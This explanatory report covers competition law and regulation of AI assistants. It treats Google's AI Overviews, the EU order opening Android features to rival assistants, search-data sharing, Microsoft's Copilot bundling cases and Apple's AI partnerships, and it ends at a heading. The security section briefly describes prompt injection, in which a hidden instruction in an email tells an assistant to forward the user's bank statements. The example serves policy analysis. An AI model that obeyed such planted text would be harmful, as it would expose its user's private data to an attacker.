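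Whether the rule covers an AI answer may depend more on the answer's content than on its label. An AI answer that explains how vaccines work, using web pages and linking to them, looks like a search feature under the reasoning of the July decision. One that lets people compare hotels by price and start a booking does what Google's lodging service does, and it would be odd if Google could avoid the rule by having an AI model write the comparison. Google announced in May 2026 that it would build AI agents, which can carry out tasks for users, further into its search engine, so the rule is likely to cover some future answers.

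Even if every AI Overview counted as part of search, Article 6(5) would still require Google to rank results on fair and non-discriminatory conditions. A publisher could object, for example, if AI answers cited YouTube, which Google owns, ahead of better sources. Hirst reports that the Commission is also considering whether to adjust the DMA to cover AI chatbots and to write new duties for them.

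### Publishers as suppliers

Publishers also object to Google using their articles to write the answers, and this complaint would remain if Google moved AI Overviews to the bottom of the page. According to slides from Copenhagen Business School (2025), publishers could at the time refuse to let Google train its AI models on their work, but they could keep that work out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google Search, which would cause a huge drop in traffic.

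The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation into Google on 9 December 2025. It is examining whether Google fairly compensates the people and companies whose work it uses, including YouTube creators, according to PYMNTS's *Google Faces Antitrust Scrutiny Over AI Overviews and News Content* (2025). The Commission is also concerned that Google may give itself access to material that competing AI developers can't get on the same terms.

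This case falls under Article 102, so the Commission has to prove more than it did under the DMA. But it can examine unfair terms without first deciding whether an AI Overview is a separate service. The DMA decision of July 2026 did not resolve the investigation.

Google's dominance is central to the complaint. Publishers would refuse a small search engine that demanded free use of their articles in return for a listing, but they can't refuse Google so easily. A right to payment for every summary could be hard to define, though, because nobody owns facts and many pages contain the same ones. It might also favour large publishers that can afford to negotiate.

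### Britain's two rules

The UK has gone further than the EU in writing specific rules for AI answers. The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June, requires Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI. Google must also explain how it uses that content, credit it clearly and accurately, and give publishers detailed figures on how people engage with it in AI answers. Those figures could help settle the dispute over lost clicks, because Google has held most of the evidence until now.

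*UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reports that publishers that opt out keep their search ranking and that Google plans to offer the controls worldwide. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports that Google told the CMA it needed nine months to let publishers make the choice page by page. That would be around March 2027.

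The right to opt out may be worth less than it seems. If one newspaper withdraws its report of a story, Google can write the answer from ten others, and the newspaper's link will still appear below it. A publisher gains real bargaining power only if its material is hard to replace or if many publishers withdraw together. The CMA appears to recognise this risk. It has told Parliament that it will monitor publishers' income, and it says it is ready to work on payment for content if the rule does not secure "a fair exchange of value".

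The second rule, the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), followed on 17 June. It makes Google rank unpaid results, including those inside AI answers, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google must apply the same criteria to its own content as to other people's. It can't consider whether a publisher buys advertising from Google, and the CMA considers that the rule already stops Google from rewarding publishers that agree to appear in AI features. Google must also notify publishers of important changes and give them a way to complain about them.

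Google asked for an exemption so it could experiment with both new features and improvements to existing ones. The CMA agreed to a narrower exemption. For up to six months after launching a new feature, Google may depart from its duty to treat its own and rival services alike, but only as far as necessary to work out where the feature belongs on the page. Improvements to existing features qualify only with the CMA's approval. Press Gazette's *CMA says Google rankings must be fairer and more transparent* reports that the Professional Publishers Association still thinks the exemption gives Google "too much room" because six months is a long time for a publisher that is losing readers.

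Google needs the exemption to test the position of a new feature, which implies that the main rule affects where Google can put its own features. So Google may eventually have to justify the position of an AI answer by its usefulness to readers. That is a much weaker constraint than a ban, since Google will often be able to show that people find the answer useful. The rule doesn't cover adverts, and the CMA has left possible measures on specialised search services, such as flight comparison, for later.

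### Why American law has no general ban

The Sherman Act doesn't require a monopolist to treat rivals as well as it treats itself. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a monopolist generally has no duty to help its competitors. It reasoned that companies invest less if they must share what they build, and that judges are poorly suited to setting the terms of sharing. The exceptions are narrow. For example, a company may risk liability if it ends a profitable arrangement with a rival mainly to drive that rival out of the market.

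American courts are also reluctant to punish product design. The appeals court in *Microsoft* said that judges should be very sceptical of claims that a design change harmed competition, because most such changes are improvements. But it still condemned some of the ways Microsoft had built its browser into Windows, so a monopolist's design choices can be illegal. The plaintiff must prove that the particular design harmed competition and that the harm outweighed any benefit to users.

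The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied similar thinking to Google's results page. It investigated for years whether Google favoured its own services and closed the case in 2013. In its view, Google had introduced its own content largely to answer questions faster and better. Srinivasan recounts that Google made limited promises, including some about its use of material from other sites, but that the FTC imposed no general duty of neutrality. Mehta likewise refused to add a ban on self-preferencing to the search judgment.

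Congress could change the law on whether platforms may favor their own products. In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have restricted this practice by the largest platforms, but Congress did not pass it. Opponents feared that companies would remove useful features to avoid lawsuits, while supporters thought that case-by-case litigation was too slow for fast-moving markets. Srinivasan suggests a smaller step, in which the FTC would use its existing powers to require AI answers to name their sources and link to them where feasible. Google could still decide how to rank websites and lay out its pages.

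Without a general ban to rely on, American publishers have challenged the terms on which Google uses their content. Chegg, an online study-help company, sued Google in Washington in February 2025, and Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, followed that September. Both accused Google of reciprocal dealing, alleging that it sends visitors to their sites only if they also supply material for its AI answers, and that its search monopoly lets it impose this condition. Google called the claims meritless and said that AI Overviews send people to a wider range of websites.

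This approach is stronger under American law than a plain complaint about ranking, because courts have long accepted that a monopolist's conditions can be unlawful. Mehta's finding that Google has a monopoly in search also helps, as long as it survives the appeal. But publishers need to show that Google's condition harmed competition in some market, and losing visitors isn't enough to prove that. Google can reply that it has always copied parts of web pages to produce search results, and that an AI Overview is a longer version of the extract it has shown under each link for decades.

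## What must Google open to rival assistants on Android?

By 1 August 2027, Google must let rival AI assistants in the EU use 11 Android features as effectively as its own services do. These features let an assistant respond to a wake phrase, read the screen and carry out tasks in other apps. The European Commission issued the order on 16 July 2026 under Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act. For five of the features, Google may require rivals to be certified under a scheme that it will help run. Google has challenged the order in court.

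### What a downloaded assistant can't do

The Commission identifies four stages in how an assistant handles a request: invocation, context, actions and resources. Gemini has an advantage at each of them. If someone asks a phone across the kitchen to book a taxi to the restaurant Ana suggested, the assistant has to hear the request (invocation), find out which restaurant Ana meant (context) and order the taxi (actions). It also needs enough computing power to do this quickly (resources).

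Users can activate Gemini by saying "Hey Google", even when the screen is off, because a low-power chip in the phone listens constantly for the phrase. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a Bruegel paper by the economist Fiona Scott Morton, reports that Google has closed this route to other developers. Someone who prefers a downloaded assistant has to open the app by hand. Google has also reserved the long press on the home button for its own services, which can then access what is on the screen.

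To find the restaurant, the assistant may need to look through messages, emails or a calendar. Android has a central system, AppSearch, for searching data that apps keep on the phone. An assistant can use AppSearch only while it is the phone's default assistant, and a phone can have only one default assistant at a time. A downloaded assistant therefore can't search this data alongside Gemini.

Gemini can book the taxi in two ways. If the taxi company has prepared its app for assistants, Gemini can instruct the app directly through a system called App Functions. Otherwise, Gemini can use a system called Computer Control, which opens the app in a separate virtual window and works through the screens as a person would, while the user does something else. Google has reserved Computer Control for its own services. A rival may be able to book taxis over the internet, but it would need a separate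 arrangement with each taxi company.

Assistants also work faster when the phone does some of the processing. Gemini Nano, a small AI model that Google supplies for Android, can run without an internet connection. Scott Morton describes it as reserved for Google's services, but the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes it as already open to other developers, though without a guarantee of equal performance. The Commission's account is more recent and follows months of technical meetings with Google, so Gemini probably has better access to the model, but not sole access. Google's apps can also run more freely in the background, which matters for tasks that take several minutes.

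A weakness at any stage can make the whole request fail. If an assistant responds to its own name but can't open the taxi app, the user still has to book the taxi. However, many popular uses of AI, such as drafting a letter or explaining a medical term, need little of this access. That may help to explain why ChatGPT has done so well without it.

### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies "effective interoperability", free of charge, with the hardware and software features that its own services use through its operating system. Their access must be as good as that of the gatekeeper's own services. If Gemini can read the screen, for example, a rival must be able to read it equally well. The gatekeeper may take only "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity of the system, and it must justify them.

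This duty has applied to Android since March 2024, but the article doesn't mention wake phrases or AI models. The Commission can fill in such details through specification proceedings, in which it has six months to set out what a gatekeeper must do. It opened the Android proceedings on 27 January 2026 and published draft measures for comment in April.

The July decision is binding, and the Commission could fine Google if it fails to comply. The decision itself carries no fine and does not find that Google broke the law.

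### The eleven features

| Feature | What a rival assistant must be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or navigation bar | Open from any screen and receive information about what the user is viewing | No |
| Always-on wake phrase | Respond to its own phrase, even when the screen is off | No |
| Central access to apps' data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
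| Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured integration with apps | Send other apps direct instructions, such as to schedule a meeting | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
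| Models already on the phone | Use Gemini Nano with the same performance as Google's services | No |
| A rival's own models on the phone | Run them under the same conditions as Google's models | No |
| Background running | Keep working under the same rules as Google's apps | No |

The Commission counts 11 features. *Keeping the Gate* (2026), an analysis on Wolters Kluwer's competition law blog, counts 12 because it treats access to Google's own services as a separate feature. The Commission includes that access under structured integration, which covers Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. The April draft had 13 features, including one for unprompted suggestions, which are now part of context-aware intelligence.

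Google must provide almost everything in Android 18, the next major version, no later than 1 August 2027. The draft had set 1 January 2027 for most features. Google has until 1 August 2028 for one part of voice activation, which is letting several assistants listen for their own phrases at the same time.

Many people use more than one assistant, and during that extra year, those who want to call another one by voice may have to give up "Hey Google".

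The order covers Android phones from every manufacturer, not just Google's Pixels. Google can't make rivals' users go through unnecessarily cumbersome settings, and it can't limit access to the phone's default assistant. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, it must offer the function to rivals as soon as its own services can use it. It must also provide documentation and let developers test their products before release.

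Phone makers don't have to add hardware, and Google can't pass the work of opening Android on to them. Phone makers can still pre-install apps, choose the defaults and charge companies for that placement, so Gemini can remain the assistant people find on a new phone. The order makes rival assistants more useful to people who install them, but it doesn't bring them to anyone else's attention. If people underrate these assistants as they underrated Bing, better functions won't change the minds of people who never try them.

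Rivals will also depend on app developers, because an app's developer and its user must both agree before the app shares data with an assistant or takes instructions from it. The Commission expects developers to cooperate because assistants could bring them more customers. A developer with its own assistant might be less willing.

### Certification by a competitor

The five features for which rivals may need certification include most of what an assistant needs to understand a request and act on it. Because these features are sensitive, the Commission allows Google to require that rivals meet privacy, security and integrity standards, but Google can't add commercial conditions.

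Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 for the Commission and outsiders to comment on, and final terms by 1 May. It must accept applications from that day, and each decision must come within four weeks. A company that applies immediately should therefore have an answer by the end of May, two months before the main deadline.

Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, but Google will approve those bodies. According to Wolters Kluwer, Google can also revoke a certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. The measures don't specify how strong that evidence must be.

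Some of the conditions are also vague. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" and be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software that acts on its own. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems. Competent engineers, including Google's, could disagree about whether an assistant meets these conditions.

The Commission took a firmer line with Apple. In March 2025, it specified how Apple must open iOS to other companies' connected devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. It said the choice of who benefits from interoperability "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper". It also distinguished the integrity of an operating system from security and privacy more broadly, and found that EU lawmakers had considered and rejected those broader grounds for refusing access. A gatekeeper could not restrict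 other companies just because it didn't trust them, since nobody else could check that judgement. The Android conditions seem much closer to making access depend on trust.

The Apple decision was also easier to check in at least one respect. It set figures for the speed and delay of a Wi-Fi connection, while the draft for Android contained fewer such figures, according to Wolters Kluwer. The final Android measures are looser than the draft in places. In April, the Commission proposed requiring Google to open particular programming interfaces (APIs), the channels through which one program uses another. For several features, it now requires only that rivals be able to do the same thing. An outsider can test whether a documented interface works, but proving that a rival's assistant performs worse than Gemini takes much more effort. Google also no longer has to prepare a public version of most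 progress reports unless the Commission asks for one.

It is reasonable to treat assistants differently from headphones, because a faulty assistant could empty a bank account, while faulty headphones may drop a call. According to the Wolters Kluwer analysis, this difference in risk is the more likely explanation for the Commission's change of approach. The risk justifies careful screening, but it doesn't justify giving Google a leading role, because Google competes with the assistants it would screen. The Commission could have reduced this conflict of interest by choosing the certifiers and the appeal body itself. As it is, much depends on how strictly the Commission reviews Google's draft terms in February.

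### Security and privacy

Google's main objection is that the order would "weaken vital security protections on Android", in the words of Oliver Bethell, its senior director of competition, whom The News International quotes in its 2026 article *Google challenges EU orders to open android and search data to rivals*. Apple and ICLE made this argument in more detail when they responded to the April draft.

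One danger is prompt injection, in which an assistant reads text written by an attacker and mistakes it for an instruction from its user. In the taxi example, the email about dinner might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's bank statements. An assistant that can read data from many apps and operate them might carry out that instruction, while one that can only answer questions might do little harm.

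Apple (2026) called the draft a "large-scale security and privacy experiment" on European users and argued that Google would have no way to exclude a developer it knew to be dangerous. Certification and the power to suspend an assistant now address much of that complaint. The risk of prompt injection is a reason to set high standards for every assistant, but it doesn't justify reserving these functions for Gemini, which also reads emails and web pages.

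ICLE replies that Google has good reasons to trust its own software more than other developers'. Google can review its own code before release and withdraw it quickly if something goes wrong. ICLE also objected that the draft required "objective and verifiable evidence" of a risk before Google could act, even though security engineers often guard against attacks that nobody has yet attempted. That criticism of the draft seems fair, but the final decision lets Google set conditions for the five restricted features in advance.

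Consent is a harder problem. The Commission relies partly on users to decide which assistants may use which features, and EU laws on data protection and product security still apply. Apple doubts that people can understand the combined effect of giving several apps permanent permissions. A person might let an assistant read the screen to translate a menu, then forget that it can also read their messages.

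This objection is strongest for ambient data, which is not a restricted feature. An assistant needs the user's consent, but not a certificate, for live access to the microphone, camera and screen. Apple also warned that an app could record people by accident if it wrongly detects its wake phrase. The Commission answers that rivals must follow the same rules on consent and awareness as Google. Those rules may protect users less well when they know nothing about the developer.

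Apple proposes that rival assistants instead send their requests to a trusted agent inside the operating system, which would check each one and carry it out. A rival could still book a taxi, but it would not need direct access to the user's messages or apps. This might well be safer, but it would also let the owner of the operating system decide what every rival can do, which is the problem Article 6(7) is meant to solve. Apple has its own interest in the outcome, because the same article applies to iOS.

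### Would equal access help competition?

Scott Morton begins the case for the order by noting that most people carry one phone. An assistant that works badly on that phone has few other ways to reach the phone's owner during the day. Android accounts for about 60% of mobile users in the EU, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). A rival assistant that loses users early may also have less data to learn from.

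She fears the market could "tip", meaning one company gets so far ahead that others can't recover. After the long cases over search, she expects preventing a monopoly in assistants to be easier than breaking one up. She accepts, though, that it isn't clear whether Google will try to shut rivals out.

She also expects the order to attract investment to Europe, whose companies receive 6% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, compared with 61% for American companies. This part of her case is weaker, because the order also gives companies based elsewhere access to European users, so a developer in California will have the same rights as one in Paris.

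ICLE thinks the order may weaken competition by helping the market leader, OpenAI, at the expense of Google, a challenger. OpenAI's ChatGPT had about 70% of AI chatbot use in the EU in April 2026. In ICLE's view, close integration with Android is one of the few advantages Google has over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the companies best placed to use the functions Google must now share.

That objection is serious, but it overstates what Google loses. Gemini keeps all its functions, its place on new phones and its connection to Google's other products. Google loses only the ability to stop rivals on Android from working equally well. A small newcomer gets the same access as OpenAI and may need it more, since few people will seek out an unfamiliar product that also works worse.

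ICLE also questions whether phones are an important route to AI users. It cites figures showing 813 million Gemini sessions on desktop computers and 369 million on mobile devices in October 2025. These figures were compiled by a commercial website and may miss requests to the assistant built into Android. Low use on phones could also result from the restrictions, since people may not ask a downloaded assistant to book a taxi if it can't.

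The effect on innovation is uncertain. ITIF (2026) argues that the draft would discourage companies from improving Android and effectively treat Google as a public utility. Apple adds that rivals would get free use of on-device models that cost billions of dollars to develop. Google has less reason to invest in a new Android function for Gemini if its competitors receive it on the same day, but those competitors have more reason to invest because they can build products that depend on it. The balance may differ between a simple wake phrase and an expensive model like Gemini Nano.

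Google could also respond by withholding new functions from Europe. ICLE warned of this, and Apple has already delayed its new version of Siri in the EU, blaming the DMA. If Google did the same, assistants on Android in Europe would compete on equal terms but have fewer functions, at least for a while.

Nobody has measured how many people would switch assistants if Gemini and its rivals had the same access to Android. The order doesn't depend on that number, because Article 6(7) applies regardless of Gemini's market position.

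### Search data for chatbots

The Commission's other decision of 16 July requires Google to share anonymised search data with rivals from January 2027. It is based on Article 6(11) of the DMA and is separate from the data sharing ordered in the United States. AI chatbots that search the web can qualify for the data. Google argued that they are virtual assistants rather than search engines, but the Commission found that their search components collect, index and rank pages in much the same way as search engines do. Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but PPC Land reports that only one company had licensed it, and that company had acquired only a small sample. Google's privacy rules excluded any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the previous 13 months. This removed 90% to 100% of unique queries, including the rare ones that rivals most need. The new decision sets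 a different anonymisation method and a price based on Google's costs. It also lets Google refuse applicants that pose serious security risks. Google said in April that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries to named people under the draft rules. The Commission revised the draft after outside testing, but Bethell says the anonymisation is still insufficient. The Commission can change the method again if independent evaluations find problems.

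### The challenge in court

Sood (2026) reported on 29 September, in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, that Google has challenged both decisions in the General Court. Under EU law, a decision stays in force during a challenge unless the court suspends it. The General Court took four years to rule on the Commission's Android fine. At that pace, Google would have to open the features well before it learned whether the order was lawful.

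The judges may have to decide how far specification can go. Apple argues that Article 6(7) covers only features the gatekeeper's own services already use, and that the Commission can't demand new ones or extend access to uses the gatekeeper doesn't pursue itself. The Commission says it is only explaining an existing duty. It has published more than 300 pages of reasoning for the search-data decision. For Android, it released 32 pages of measures in July and promised to publish the full decision, with its reasoning, later.

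In July 2026, the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation as a gatekeeper, in which Apple had argued that the interoperability duty was unlawful. The judges found that argument inadmissible because the duty had no direct legal connection with the designation, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. They did not decide whether the duty is lawful.

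## Has Microsoft's bundling of Copilot broken any law?

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have found that Microsoft broke the law by bundling Copilot. Australia's consumer regulator is suing the company over how clearly it described subscribers' options when it added Copilot to their plans, and the British and Italian authorities are investigating similar concerns. Competition authorities in Britain and the United States are looking at the bundling itself, but neither has ruled on it.

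### Where Copilot appears and what people can refuse

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products, including a general assistant much like ChatGPT and tools that work inside Word and Excel. The most expensive version can search a company's emails and files. Microsoft changes the arrangements often, so each entry below has a date.

| Place | How Copilot gets there | What people can refuse |
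|---|---|---|
| Windows 11 | Microsoft launched it as a sidebar in September 2023 and made it an ordinary app in 2024 | Owners can uninstall the app |
| Keyboard | Microsoft announced a Copilot key for new computers in January 2024 | Since late 2024, owners have been able to assign the key to some other apps |
| Edge browser | Microsoft has included a Copilot button since 2023 | Users can hide the button, and since March 2024 those in the European Economic Area (EEA) can uninstall Edge |
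| Work computers with Microsoft 365 | Microsoft said in September 2025 that it would install a Copilot app automatically, except in the EEA | Administrators could opt out |
| Microsoft 365 Personal and Family | Microsoft added Copilot in Australia in October 2024 and worldwide in January 2025 | Existing subscribers could move to a cheaper plan without it for a limited time |
| Microsoft 365 for business | Many licences included a basic version, Copilot Chat, as of June 2026 | Businesses pay extra for the full version only if they want it |

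Copilot's placement in Windows and Edge doesn't stop anyone from using ChatGPT, and a user who knows the settings can reverse most of it. The household subscriptions are different because Microsoft raised their price to include Copilot, and a subscriber who switches it off in Word still pays for it.

### The Australian case

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft and its Australian subsidiary in October 2025. When Microsoft added Copilot a year earlier, it raised the annual price of its Personal plan from A$109 to A$159 and its Family plan from A$139 to A$179 (Neilson, 2025, *Microsoft tricked customers into paying higher for AI, ACCC alleges*).

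In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft presented only two choices to about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal: accept Copilot at the higher price, or cancel. Microsoft also had a "Classic" plan that kept their existing features at the old price without Copilot, but the ACCC says that subscribers could find it only by starting to cancel.

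The ACCC's evidence includes Microsoft's email about the price change and a blog post, according to JURIST's *Australia Competition and Consumer Commission sues Microsoft for misleading consumers* (2025). The ACCC wants penalties, redress for customers and court orders against Microsoft. Comms Room's *ACCC says Microsoft misled 2.7 million Australians on Microsoft 365 upgrades* puts the maximum penalty for each breach at the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit Microsoft gained, or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

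If all 2.7 million subscribers had paid the annual increase once, Microsoft would have received an extra A$108 million to A$135 million. Its actual benefit must be lower, since some people cancelled or found the Classic plan, and others would have chosen Copilot anyway.

Microsoft at first said only that it was reviewing the claim, iTnews reported in *ACCC accuses Microsoft of misleading 2.7 million Australians over M365 fees*. In November 2025 it apologised to subscribers, said it could have been clearer about the plans without AI, and offered refunds to people who switched to Classic by the end of the year. The apology makes it harder for Microsoft to argue that its emails were complete, but it is not an admission that they broke the law. The case does not appear to have been decided or settled.

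### Why this is not a tying case

Consumer law protects people from false or misleading statements, so the ACCC doesn't have to prove that Microsoft has market power or that any rival lost a customer. A small software company could face the same claim for sending the same emails.

The ACCC's claim depends on the Classic plan, because it accuses Microsoft of hiding that plan from subscribers. In a tying case, the plan would help Microsoft, because it shows that existing subscribers could get Word and Excel without Copilot. If Microsoft had offered no such plan and had told subscribers so, the ACCC's case would have been weaker and a tying case stronger.

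A plaintiff alleging tying could reply that the option to subscribe without Copilot meant little because few people knew about it. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* explains that new subscribers never had that option, because Microsoft stopped selling them the plans without Copilot. But they could still buy a version of Office outright or use Google's free Docs and Sheets. The plaintiff would therefore have to prove that Microsoft has market power in household office software, which may be harder than proving it for large businesses.

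The remedies differ too. Refunds would compensate subscribers who didn't know they had a choice, but would do little for a rival such as Anthropic, whose assistant would still compete with one that most subscribers had already paid for.

The British case raises almost the same issue. The CMA opened it under consumer law on 27 July 2026 and has made no finding, according to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026). The price of an annual Personal subscription in the UK rose from £59.99 to £84.99, according to Corbeels's *CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Pricing Disclosure* (2026). The CMA is examining whether people learned before renewal that they could avoid the extra £25, and it plans an update by the end of 2026. Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began a similar inquiry in June 2026, according to The Munich Eye's *Italian Competition Authority Investigates Microsoft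 365 Price Transparency*.

### The British inquiry into business software

The CMA's separate proposal to give Microsoft strategic market status could directly affect bundling. When it opened the investigation in May 2026, the CMA said Microsoft's business software had more than 15 million commercial users in the UK. It asked customers and rivals whether bundling, default settings or poor interoperability limited their choices.

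In October, the CMA published its proposed decision and an outline of possible measures. The consultation has since closed, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. If the CMA confirms the designation, its rules for Microsoft might cover bundles that include Copilot.

The scope of those rules would depend on what the CMA counts as business software. Its *Investigation Notice* listed security programs such as Defender among the products covered but did not settle how much of Copilot is covered. The CMA faced a similar question about Google and left the Gemini assistant out of the search designation. The case for including Copilot is stronger where it works inside Word or Excel than where it is a separate app for general questions.

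In its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026), ITIF objects that the CMA has grouped too much together by combining Windows, Microsoft 365, Copilot and other systems, whereas for search and mobile platforms it looked at particular products. This is a fair warning about Copilot, because Microsoft's strength in spreadsheets doesn't prove that it is strong in AI. But businesses often buy these products as a package, and an inquiry that examined them separately could miss the effect of selling them together.

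In June 2026, a rival complained to the CMA that Microsoft includes Copilot Chat free with many business licences, and that this makes Copilot look like the default choice for companies (*Anonymous provider of AI services*, 2026). This is a competitor's allegation, but it concerns bundling with business licences, which the household cases don't cover.

### The American investigation and the browser complaints

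Most of what the public knows about the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation comes from journalists' unnamed sources. Fortune (2024) reported in November that the FTC had sent Microsoft a demand for information, and that a key focus was how Microsoft bundles office and security software with its cloud services. About a third of the questions were about AI, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). They reflected a concern that Microsoft had dropped some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI, which would have removed a potential competitor.

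The investigation continued after the change of administration in 2025. In early 2026, the FTC sent legally enforceable demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors, and some of Bloomberg's sources said the questions covered the bundling of AI into Windows and Office. Bloomberg reported that the FTC had made no final decisions. The FTC and Microsoft declined to comment. A June 2026 Network World article, reposted by longform.social, described the investigation as still under way.

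The questions about bundling resemble those in the Internet Explorer case, but the FTC seems mainly interested in cloud computing. Rivals complain that Microsoft's licences make Windows and Office more expensive or harder to use on their clouds. The FTC could bring a case about that without mentioning Copilot.

Browser makers have also made formal complaints, mostly about Edge. In 2024 Opera challenged the European Commission's decision not to designate Edge under the DMA in the EU's General Court. In July 2025 it complained to Brazil's competition authority that Microsoft uses deals with computer makers and obstructive design to keep people on Edge. Neither case is mainly about AI, but both matter for Copilot because Edge has a Copilot button, so anything that keeps people on Edge also keeps Copilot in front of them. Opera also has a commercial interest in this, since its browser comes with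 its own AI assistant.

### What the Teams commitments offer as a model

The closest precedent for separating Copilot from Office is the European Commission's case over Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and video call program. Slack, a rival chat service, complained to the Commission in July 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office software. In June 2024 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Microsoft had been doing so since at least April 2019.

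It never made a final finding. In September 2025 it accepted binding commitments from Microsoft instead, and closed the case without a fine. Microsoft agreed to:

- sell its business suites in Europe without Teams at a lower price
- let customers with long-term licences switch to those suites
- make it easier for Teams' rivals to work with Word, Excel, Outlook and other Microsoft products
- let customers move their data out of Teams.

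The price difference is between about €1 and €8 per user per month, depending on the suite. Microsoft raised it by 50% for some suites after competitors and customers commented on its first offer. Most of the commitments last seven years, but those on interoperability and data last ten.

The size of the discount matters because a customer who declines Teams uses the saving to help pay for a rival. If the saving is too small, most customers will take Teams even if they prefer Slack. The problem is worse with Copilot. The British Classic plan saved a subscriber about £2 a month, while ChatGPT Plus cost around £20 a month in 2025. Copilot and ChatGPT Plus are not equivalent, but the saving would make few people feel able to buy ChatGPT Plus.

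The business version needs a different approach because the bundled part, Copilot Chat, has no separate price to deduct. Microsoft sells the full Copilot separately, at a list price announced in 2023 of $30 per user per month. A regulator that wanted a Teams-style discount would have to decide what the free feature is worth, perhaps based on what it costs Microsoft to run. An estimate based on running costs should be easier to defend for AI than for many kinds of software, because computing each answer costs money.

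Removing Copilot is technically possible for now, as Microsoft showed by selling the Classic plans. It may become harder as Microsoft uses AI for ordinary functions that customers might reasonably expect in any version, such as correcting spelling or searching a mailbox. A regulator could then require Microsoft to make the visible assistant optional and leave those functions in place.

The interoperability commitments may be the more useful part of the Teams precedent. A company that drops Copilot still keeps its documents in Word and its messages in Outlook, and a rival assistant that can't work with them is a poor replacement. But the commitments came more than five years after Slack's complaint, and by then many businesses had built their daily work around Teams.

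### Wide reach, modest use

Windows runs on more than a billion devices. In October 2025, Microsoft said that its Copilot products had 150 million monthly users, while OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. The comparison overstates Copilot's relative use, because a monthly count includes more occasional users than a weekly one and Microsoft's total includes specialised tools for programmers and security staff.

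Sales to businesses also looked modest. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that customers had bought 15 million licences for the full Microsoft 365 Copilot, about one for every thirty of the more than 450 million for Microsoft 365 itself. However, this figure reflects how many employers pay for an optional extra, and is weak evidence of how many people use the free version. Some shareholders have since sued Microsoft, alleging that it overstated Copilot's success (Okemwa, 2026, *Shareholders say Microsoft’s AI story doesn’t match reality as Azure's growth plateaus*), but their accusation doesn't measure use either.

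Zou's survey supports the same conclusion, since few of the Americans who had used Copilot relied on it as their main assistant. The quality of the underlying AI may not fully explain this, because Copilot has run largely on OpenAI's models for most of its existence. People seem to have chosen ChatGPT out of habit or because they preferred it as a product.

A button in Windows and a key on the keyboard have not made Copilot most people's first choice. That would hurt a tying claim in the United States, where a plaintiff would have to show actual harm to competition among assistants. It is weaker evidence about the effects of more restrictive placements. A Windows user can open ChatGPT in a browser and get nearly everything it offers, while a rival on an Android phone may lack functions that Gemini has.

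Low use doesn't rule out an effect from the bundling, since even fewer people might use Copilot without it. The more expensive household plans also bring Microsoft revenue from subscribers who never open Copilot.

The effect may be stronger at work, where employers often decide which assistants staff may use. An IT department that already has Copilot Chat in its licences, under a contract its lawyers have approved, has less reason to pay for Claude or ChatGPT. Those rivals could lose the sale even if staff rarely used Copilot, so a count of active users would not reveal the loss. The CMA could investigate this by asking businesses which assistants they considered and why they rejected any of them. In June 2026, it commissioned interviews with Microsoft's customers about their purchasing decisions and ability to switch.

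## May Apple choose one outside assistant for its devices?

Apple is generally free to choose one outside company to supply AI for its devices. No court has found that either of its AI agreements, with OpenAI and with Google, broke the law. The main legal risk is in what Apple promises its partner. A contract that kept Apple from working with the partner's rivals, or made that too expensive, could be unlawful exclusive dealing. Neither agreement is public, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' statements, press reports and filings in a Texas lawsuit.

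### Partners and own products

When Microsoft puts Copilot in Windows, it benefits directly from every person who uses Copilot instead of ChatGPT. Apple has less at stake in which outside assistant succeeds. It mainly wants people to buy iPhones, which gives it a reason to choose the best assistant and to replace one that falls behind. That reason is weaker if the assistant's developer pays Apple for the placement, because Apple may then prefer the highest bidder.

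American law also treats the two situations differently. A company that favours its own product usually acts alone, so a plaintiff has to rely on Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits monopolisation. A partnership is an agreement, and Section 1 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, even if neither company is a monopolist. A plaintiff could therefore challenge Apple's contract with OpenAI under Section 1, but not its decision to build Siri into the iPhone.

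The Supreme Court has recognised a company's general right to choose its trading partners since *United States v. Colgate* (1919). A rival has to show that Apple's agreement with another company harmed competition, not just that Apple picked that company.

### ChatGPT inside Siri and Gemini behind it

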